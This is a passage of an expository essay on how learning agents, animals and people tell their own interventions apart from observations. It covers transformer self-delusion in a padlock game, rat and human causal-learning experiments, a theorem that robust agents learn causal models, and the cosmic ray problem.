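The woman with a cold was misled by her own trials because she ignored whether she was at home or at work when she compared her colds, even though she knew. Acting for oneself therefore helps only if one also considers why one acted.

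Schulte and Poupart justify the condition by saying that an agent is "transparent to itself". This is reasonable for a program whose inputs are all recorded, but people are less transparent. Suppose someone makes tea when she feels a cold lifting, without noticing that the feeling prompts her to do so. She will find that tea goes with quick recovery, and she cannot adjust for the feeling because she is unaware that it affects her behaviour.

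Records of other agents' behaviour can also be safe to learn from if the learner sees everything they saw. AlphaGo began by studying games between Go masters, and in Go both players see the whole board. A program that learns to drive from films taken by a drone is at a disadvantage, because the drivers braked partly in response to the tail lights of the car in front, which the films do not show. In a later paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart restate the condition as a requirement that the learner be able to carry out the policy that produced the data. The driving program does not meet it, because it cannot follow the rule "brake when the tail lights come on" without seeing the lights.

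### Learning a padlock's code by trying it

If an agent's own trials are free of this confounding, a program that has picked up a delusion from an expert's records might lose it by acting. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when all 15 of its switches are in the right position. The right positions for the first ten switches were the same in every game, and those for the last five varied at random. Experts who knew the whole code always opened the padlock without wasting a move.

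The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network that underlies most language models, on records of the experts' moves. It could learn the ten fixed positions but had no way to determine the other five. In the records, the padlock always opened once the experts had finished setting the switches. When the transformer made its own guesses, it still predicted that the padlock would open.

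Further training on games the program had played itself, including its failures, reduced a measure of the error in its expectation of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which it found the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The extra training corrected what the program expected from its moves but made it little better at choosing them. A program that learned only from random moves, without expert records, succeeded in 0.05 per cent of games, so the records were still very useful.

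The padlock program learned from its guesses together with the padlock's response, so this result is compatible with the warning by Ortega and colleagues that training a language model on its own output may strengthen its delusions, though the two seem to conflict. Their warning concerns a model whose text ends up on the web, where later models learn from it as if informed people had written it. A model learns nothing more about who wrote a paper by rereading a guess that Maxwell did, but it does learn something if somebody has added that the guess was wrong.

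Developers do train language models on responses to the models' own output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training makes models more capable partly by reducing this kind of delusion, but they tested only small programs on simple games and left full-scale language models to later work. The feedback also has to come from someone who knows the answer, because a rater who has never heard of the paper may prefer a confident "Maxwell" to an honest "I don't know".

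### Rats at a lever and people at a control panel

Animals face a version of the same problem. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (*Science*, 2006), Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues reported that rats treat events they observe differently from events they cause. The rats first learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food (Tone ← Light → Food). A rat that later hears the tone on its own might infer that the light has come on, and so expect food. But if the rat produced the tone itself by pressing a lever, the tone is no longer evidence that the light came on.

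As expected, rats that heard the tone without causing it searched the feeder more than rats that produced it with the lever. Other rats had learned the chain Tone → Light → Food, in which producing the tone should bring food, and they searched about equally whether or not they had caused the tone.

In 2009, Dwyer, Starns and Honey challenged this interpretation, arguing that pressing a lever may simply compete with going to the feeder, so a rat that has just pressed will search less regardless of what it believes. This is a simpler explanation than causal reasoning for the difference in the first group. On its own, it doesn't explain why the rats that had learned the chain showed no such difference, since they also had a lever to press. The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that rats represent their own actions as interventions.

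People learn causal structure better when they can intervene. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004), David Lagnado and Steven Sloman had people learn about a causal chain, such as one variable affecting a second, which affects a third. Some only watched, while others could set variables themselves. Those who intervened picked the right graph more often. The advantage seemed to come largely from timing, because people who intervene can assume that whatever changes next is an effect of what they did. Further experiments ruled out the explanation that causal graphs suggest, which is that those who intervened had simply received more informative data.

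Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that people often don't need to infer causes from observation alone, because intervening makes causal learning so much simpler. The timing cue, that a change comes right after an action, works well for a light switch. It fails when the change was about to happen anyway, as when a passenger presses a disconnected button just before the lift doors close. If people rely on this cue instead of the logic of interventions, they will quickly learn what the switch does but will also wrongly conclude that the button closes the doors.

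### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A program that confuses its own choices with the expert's can still predict the expert perfectly, but it fails when circumstances change and whoever is choosing knows less than the expert. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove more generally that an agent that performs well under enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

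An agent's regret measures how well it copes with a change in its environment. Regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's own policy. Each change is an intervention that does not depend on other variables, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which change has taken place and responds with a policy.

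The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the tea example, suppose a forecaster scores 1 if she correctly predicts whether a patient will recover quickly, and 0 otherwise. She is told that, with probability *q*, someone will make the patient drink tea, and that otherwise something will prevent a quick recovery. Since 60 per cent of patients recover quickly under do(tea), the chance of a quick recovery is 0.6*q*. She should start predicting a quick recovery when this chance passes a half, at *q* = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. An outsider who sees her switch at 0.83 can calculate the 60 per cent. If she also switches at 0.83 when the intervention is do(no tea), the outsider can tell that, according to her forecasts, tea has no effect.

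A forecaster who thought that tea cured colds would use the 72 per cent from the woman's record. She would switch to predicting a quick recovery when *q* passed 0.5/0.72, or about 0.69. When *q* is 0.75, she would therefore predict a quick recovery and be right 45 per cent of the time. The opposite prediction would be right 55 per cent of the time, so her regret is 0.10.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any of these changes, its policies determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model that may omit weak causal links, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with little regret.

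The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome fluctuates but never its average, and so never affects the best choice. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, because an agent with one policy that always works does not need to learn anything. Finally, it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, just as a forecast does not affect a cold.

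The second assumption excludes most of the beliefs an agent has about its own effects. Richens and Everitt used it to simplify their proofs and expected others to be able to remove it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. In the same year, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned approximately how its actions change its environment.

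These results do not apply to the tribe that prays before dawn, because it achieves only one goal in one way. If its members also had to bring about a sunrise without praying, their model would imply that this was impossible, even though it requires no effort.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents must discover changes through their senses, whereas the agents Richens and Everitt study are told about each change directly. Richens and Everitt answer that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told must know at least as much. The 2026 paper goes further and studies agents that see only their own history, so any knowledge they have of the environment must be in their memory.

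The other objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policies, but the agent may not contain anything that works like a model. This is correct, and it matters to anyone who hopes to find such a model inside a neural network. It matters less if having a causal belief just means being disposed to choose accordingly, as in theories that derive causal models from preferences.

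### Actions as signs of a faulty agent

The prize program took its own choice as evidence of where the prize was. An agent can also take its choice as evidence of what kind of agent it is. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses.

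The best strategy is to play three diamonds. Suppose a program learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. If the program chooses its moves by predicting what a winner would do, it will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. It favors the heart because most players who started with a diamond made a mistake later. The program would never make that mistake, because the only winners who started with a diamond played two more, and it would do the same.

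Retraining the program on its own winning games corrects this. The program wins every game that it starts with a diamond and half of those that it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game that has a fixed number of steps and ends in either a win or a loss, as long as the program starts with some chance of taking every action. An action with a probability of zero stays at zero, because doubling zero gives zero.

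The cosmic ray problem, a thought experiment from agent foundations (the theoretical study of idealised agents), shows what can happen in that case. A robot can go left, which is worth 5, or right, which is worth 10. It knows that left is worth 5 but has never gone right. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had struck its circuits and damaged them. A damaged robot can expect to do badly, say −100, wherever it goes. The robot reasons that if it finds itself going right, it must be damaged, so

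E[utility | right] = −100.

The robot goes left every time. Unlike the tribe's belief about the sun, the robot's belief that going right would be a sign of damage is true, since only a cosmic ray would ever make it go right. Its error is to treat going right as bad for that reason, although going right would not cause any damage.

The graph is the familiar one with a common cause: Ray → Right and Ray → Utility, with a further arrow from Right to Utility. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the correct calculation is

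E[utility | do(right)] = 0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−100) ≈ 10.

However, the robot cannot do this calculation from experience, because the 10 is the value of going right when undamaged, and the robot has never done that. Treating its action as an intervention removes a bad reason for avoiding the right-hand path, but the robot still doesn't know what is there. If its best guess for the value of going right is 4, it will go left anyway.

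Occasional random choices would solve both problems. If the robot goes right at random once in a thousand trips, the chance that it is damaged, given that it is going right, falls from certainty to about one in a thousand. Once it has seen what the path is worth, it then calculates about 9.9 even if it treats its action as evidence.

This works only if the robot accepts that the random choice is random. If it believes that an undamaged robot would never risk an unknown path, it will treat taking one as a sign that it is damaged, and attribute whatever it finds there to luck or faulty sensors. The random choices must also be part of its design, because a robot that decides each time whether to experiment will decide against it for the same reason that it goes left.
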